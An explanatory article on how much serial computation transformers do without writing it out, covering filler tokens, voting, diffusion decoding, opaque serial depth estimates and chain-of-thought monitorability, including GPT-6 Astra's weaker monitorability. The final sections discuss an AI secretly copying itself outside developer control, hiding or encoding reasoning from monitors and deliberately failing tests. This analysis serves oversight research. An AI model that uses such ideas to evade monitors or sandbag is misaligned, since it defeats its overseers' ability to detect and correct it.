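Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model more positions to compute with before it answers. Pause tokens do the same with a special symbol. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. With dots before the answer, the transformers solved problems they could not solve when they answered immediately.

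This task suits filler tokens because the checks are independent. A list of 30 numbers contains 4,060 groups of three, and different positions can check different groups at the same time. But learning to use the dots was difficult and required training examples whose detailed steps could run in parallel.

The filler dots add no serial depth. Their content is known in advance, so the model can process them all in one pass. Writing them one by one takes more passes, but no dot carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer.

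Even if the number of blank tokens, such as dots, carries information, the model stays in TC0 as long as that number is at most polynomial in *n*. A circuit can test every possible number in parallel, find the first one at which the model would stop, and take the answer from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that, under suitable assumptions about attention, a fixed number of layers with polynomially many blank tokens can compute essentially everything in TC0 and nothing beyond it. Blank tokens can therefore make fuller use of a fixed depth, but they cannot replace a chain of steps in which each depends on earlier results.

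If filler tokens replace a finished chain, the task's ceiling limits accuracy again, and accuracy can fall below it. When He and colleagues erased the chains of small transformers trained to write running products, accuracy fell to chance even for groups that a fixed depth can handle. The networks had learned to depend on a chain even though the task did not require one for those groups.

### Voting over many answers

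Sampling many one-pass answers and choosing the most common one adds only width. A circuit can contain a copy of the model for each sample and count the votes with majority gates. If the number of samples is polynomial in *n*, the circuit stays in TC0. So if TC0 differs from NC1, voting over one-pass answers cannot keep accuracy on random sequences of A5 elements noticeably above 1/60 at every length.

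Some evaluations count a problem as solved if any one of several attempts is right, which can hide this limit. A5 problems have only 60 possible answers, so 256 random guesses include the right one 98.6 percent of the time. A grader must still pick out the right answer, and a one-pass grader cannot do so for every input length if TC0 differs from NC1.

Voting over whole chains is different because each chain has its own serial depth. Suppose a model gets each step in A5 right 90 percent of the time and otherwise writes a random wrong product. After 32 steps, its answer is right about 5 percent of the time, while each of the 59 wrong answers appears about 1.6 percent of the time. Among 1,000 chains, the right answer would get about 48 votes and each wrong answer about 16, so the right answer would almost certainly win.

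This advantage shrinks quickly as chains get longer. After 100 steps, the right answer is only about 0.002 percentage points more common than each wrong one, and a reliable vote would take hundreds of millions of chains. Lowering the error rate per step would help far more than sampling more chains. Voting also fails if a systematic mistake makes one wrong answer more common than the right one.

Sampling in rounds adds depth if each attempt builds on the previous one. If the model answers in a single pass each round, a fixed number of rounds adds only a fixed number of passes.

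### Diffusion decoding

A diffusion language model can write tokens out of order. In a common version, it starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats for the remaining blanks. Each round is one pass through the model and can use the tokens kept from earlier rounds, so the serial depth depends on the number of rounds, not the length of the text.

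A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens in 20 rounds applies 1,200 layers in sequence, compared with 60,000 if it writes one token per pass. If it uses 20 rounds for every problem, it is another pipeline with a constant number of passes. If it fills in one token per round, its computation can be as deep as an ordinary chain of thought.

A model can safely fill in many tokens at once when they do not depend on each other. With the cups, if the model writes the row after the hundredth swap before filling in the earlier rows, it must combine all the swaps up to that point in one pass. It can use fewer rounds than there are swaps, but only as far as its layers can combine several swaps in one round.

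The table lists how much depth each method adds and how well it is known to transfer.

| Method | Depth added | Evidence of transfer to harder instances |
|---|---|---|
| Looping a block of layers | One run of the block per loop | Mazes from 9×9 to 59×59 and questions from 12 to 19 hops, but too many loops can hurt |
| Continuous thoughts, one after another | One pass per thought | Unclear |
| Latent thoughts refined together | One pass per round | Unclear |
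| Recurrent layers with a full matrix update | Grows with log *n* or faster | One or two layers can learn A5; transfer to longer sequences is less clear |
| Filler or pause tokens | None | Can help with parallel work, but cannot take a model beyond TC0 |
| Voting over one-pass answers | None | Cannot exceed the task's ceiling |
| Voting over chains of thought | None beyond that of a single chain | Helps only while the right answer is the most common one |
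| Diffusion decoding | One pass per round | Unclear |

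## How much current models compute without writing it out

The circuit theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not determine how much a particular model can compute before it writes its next token. Researchers estimate this either by calculating the length of the longest hidden computation from the model's design or by testing which problems the model solves when it has to answer immediately.

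### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do between two interpretable outputs. People can read an ordinary language model's tokens but not its vectors, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Layers are an awkward unit of depth because it is unclear whether a step such as normalization counts as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count gates instead. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Adding *n* numbers with these gates takes a tree with log2 *n* levels, whereas majority gates can do it in constant depth.

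The worked example is a feed-forward network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
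| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. If each hidden layer were 256 times as wide, with 1,024 units, every sum would take ten levels instead of two, and the total depth would rise to 25, less than three times as much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Depth for *T* tokens | Depth at the longest context |
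|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log2 *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log2 *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log2 *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log2 *T* | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the depth of the largest model.

These figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and finding the shallowest one is probably infeasible. Upper bounds are the useful kind for oversight because they rule out any longer hidden computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 percent higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways of shortening the circuit. For a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active weights, meaning the weights it uses for each token, the program calculated a bound of 4,096, compared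 with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The two designs also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models are shallower.

### Readable and unreadable steps

Opaque serial depth depends on how a model passes on its intermediate results. The table below uses an assumed depth of 10,000 for one forward pass.

| How the model works | Longest hidden computation |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 10,000 |
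| Repeats all its layers four times per token | 40,000 |
| Feeds back 1,000 continuous thoughts | About 10 million |
| Reads and writes a memory of vectors that persists between conversations | No fixed limit |

A model that writes 1,000 tokens does about 10 million dependent operations, but it produces readable text after every 10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have high serial depth and low opaque serial depth.

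Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no formal test for which outputs count as readable, so somebody has to decide. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a more specific but fairly permissive rule for its own variant of the measure. Tokens count if the model first learned them by imitating text or other material that people can understand, and if nobody has since added new symbols or made the model use the old ones to encode another kind of data. These tokens still count even if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this drawback so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains a model.

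Redwood Research also uses more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One such gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative total with zero. The same calculation takes three levels in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' circuits. With the more powerful gates, the bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. This is the total depth of 22 layers of depth 73, four of depth 79 and a final stage of depth 32 that chooses the token. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers constructed the circuits, so comparing models requires using the same method for each.

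For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

depth = *L* × (4⌈log2 *d*⌉ + ⌈log2 *T*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers and *d* the vector length. A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a context of a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Doubling the vector length adds 240, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,100.

No open-weight model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000 by this measure. Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep scaling models the same way, depth will double only every three to four years. Running all of a model's layers twice per token would double its depth immediately.

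### Why a deep network may still do little

The calculated bound depends only on the network's design, so a network with random weights has the same bound as a trained one. Training can teach a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in one pass, which increases its ability without changing its depth.

Some depth is also irrelevant to reasoning. Redwood Research found unusually high depth per layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 61 layers. Each layer runs two long normalization procedures that each add 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200 across all layers. These procedures work on only 16 numbers at a time and have no learned weights, so they cannot contain a plan. Redwood Research considers counting them a flaw in its measure.

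A circuit only 20 gates deep can follow the five cups through a million moves, because a rearrangement takes 7 bits and one of Redwood Research's gates can therefore combine two of them. The depth bound for Gemma 3 1B is nearly a hundred times as high, but there is no evidence that the model can follow the cups that far.

When He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the A5 problem without a chain of thought, none scored above 3 percent, even with only four rotations. Guessing gives 1.7 percent. Too little depth cannot explain these failures, because combining four rotations in pairs takes only two rounds, and the models did no better on a 60-position dial, which needs only constant depth.

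### How long a task can be without a chain

A no-chain time horizon measures ability more directly. It is how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time when it has to answer at once. Researchers estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the time people need for each problem.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra. It uses 37 benchmarks from Gould, Ward and colleagues' *Think Fast* (2026), 31 of which require a single-token answer. On such problems, GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT time horizon of 3.0 minutes, with an uncertainty range of under one minute to about an hour.

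This method gave no usable answer for Astra, because it scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks and there were too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. The fitted curve put the horizon at 2.5 hours, but the uncertainty ranged from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problems. The researchers then made up ten more benchmarks with problems that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra scored nearly perfectly on gave an estimate of 9 minutes. The researchers guess that the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes.

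One commenter objected that this range follows mainly from the assumed zeros and that Astra might solve many problems longer than two hours. The result does depend heavily on those zeros. The researchers got a median estimate of 1.1 hours when they added one invented benchmark of two-hour problems, and 21 minutes when they added ten that started at two hours.

The scores are better evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, but the gains were very uneven.

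| Problems answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The lookup problems have up to ten hops, so Astra can carry out at least ten dependent steps in this format before it writes anything, unless it has found a shortcut. Ten steps is still a small number compared with the dozens of layers in a large model.

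Human time is a poor guide to the number of dependent steps. On the 16 benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate for Astra, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a task of monitoring another AI system. A person may spend twenty minutes on work that a network can do in parallel, or on a question whose answer the network remembers from training, so a twenty-minute horizon does not mean that the model can plan for twenty minutes without writing. The horizon also describes tasks that the model fails half the time. For 80 percent success, the estimate for Astra is one to two minutes.

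Adding filler tokens to a question is a way to test whether a model fails in one pass because it has too little depth. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but adds practically no depth, so the model already had enough depth for the additional problems it solved. Scores on most other benchmarks rose much less, and one fell.

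### Erasing a finished chain

A model that solves a problem with a chain of thought might have solved it without one. To test this, He and colleagues let models write a full chain, then replaced it with filler and forced an immediate answer. They used Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was then between 0.13 and 0.33, and highest for the largest model. On AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems.

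In another test that kept only the first part of the reasoning chain, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems closely followed how often that part already contained the right answer.

| Share of the chain kept | Right answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.158 | 0.133 |
| 50% | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| 75% | 0.683 | 0.600 |

This suggests that the model could rarely complete the remaining reasoning in one pass. Shuffling the sentences of a full chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, probably because one of the sentences still stated the answer.

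Shuffling the individual tokens in the reasoning chain was as harmful as erasing the chain, although 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled texts still contained the right answer. One explanation, from He and colleagues, is that restoring the order would take serial work that one pass cannot do. A simpler explanation is that shuffling destroys the information about which of the many numbers is the answer.

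These losses could overstate how much the models need their chains. A model that has always answered after a chain may do badly when filler replaces the chain, just as small networks lost their accuracy on the 60-position dial. But Kurtulush found gaps about as large between direct answers and written reasoning on competition mathematics without erasing any chains, so unfamiliar filler is probably not the main cause. Neither experiment separates the effect of serial depth from the other benefits of a chain.

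### From depth to oversight

Korbak and colleagues use the depth limit to argue that people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought. If a harmful plan requires more dependent steps than one pass can do, the model has to write out some of its reasoning. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI system that secretly starts a copy of itself outside its developer's control. The system could consider many strategies in parallel, but it would probably have to develop one and revise it several times.

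The argument covers only tasks too deep for one pass, and deliberately giving a wrong answer on a test may take hardly any reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about how low a limit on depth has to be to matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes two opposing views. Fabien Roger would describe a model as relying mainly on text even if it did up to 100,000 serial operations between readable outputs. Geoffrey Irving reports that experts on circuits think a depth limit is useful only if it is very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". If Irving means layers, the five-cups example supports this view, since 85 layers are enough for a million moves.

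Even when reasoning has to pass through the chain, the chain may not be legible. A model could follow the cups by writing one arbitrary symbol for each of the 120 possible rows. The chain would contain all the serial work, but a reader without the key couldn't understand it. The theorems of He and colleagues also apply to chains that people cannot read. The chain may also not be faithful, which would mean giving the real reasons for the answer. For example, a model can write out a calculation without saying why it is doing the calculation.

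Models have mostly used words with their usual meanings, because they learned to write from human text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies in which models could do the tasks well only with a chain of thought, and struggled to hide the relevant reasoning from a monitor while still doing them. These results support the argument, but they depend on how those models tend to write as well as on their depth.

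Longer hidden computation would weaken the argument, because models could complete a wider range of harmful tasks between two readable outputs. A model with a few loops per token would be comparable to one with more layers, but a model that fed a thousand continuous thoughts back into itself could do most of its reasoning without writing anything. Redwood Research expects that methods for interpreting a network's vectors would not soon make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

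### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, states that Astra's chains of thought are less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had another model, the monitor, read Astra's chains and answer questions about its behaviour, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced an answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths, mainly because Astra's chains were shorter and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed for longer chains, as the depth argument would predict if longer chains belong to problems that need more written steps. On two of the tests, though, the monitor did worse with Astra even when the chains were long.

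Astra also has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their chains, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told Astra to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer, which it could recall without written steps. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task requires that reasoning.

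The cause of the decline is not public. The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, another name for looped layers (cited in Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that monitoring is becoming less reliable for reasons that don't depend on architecture changes.

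Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that repeating layers does not in itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. It may reduce the number of written steps a model needs, but so could making the model larger. Redwood Research thinks the cause is unclear but that greater depth may have contributed. If OpenAI's previous models were no deeper than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep without contradicting Pachocki's statement.

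The statement also leaves open how deep the model could become. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that the statement would be true of a model that currently runs few loops but could easily run many more. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the number of loops and measuring how Astra's accuracy without written reasoning changes with more loops.
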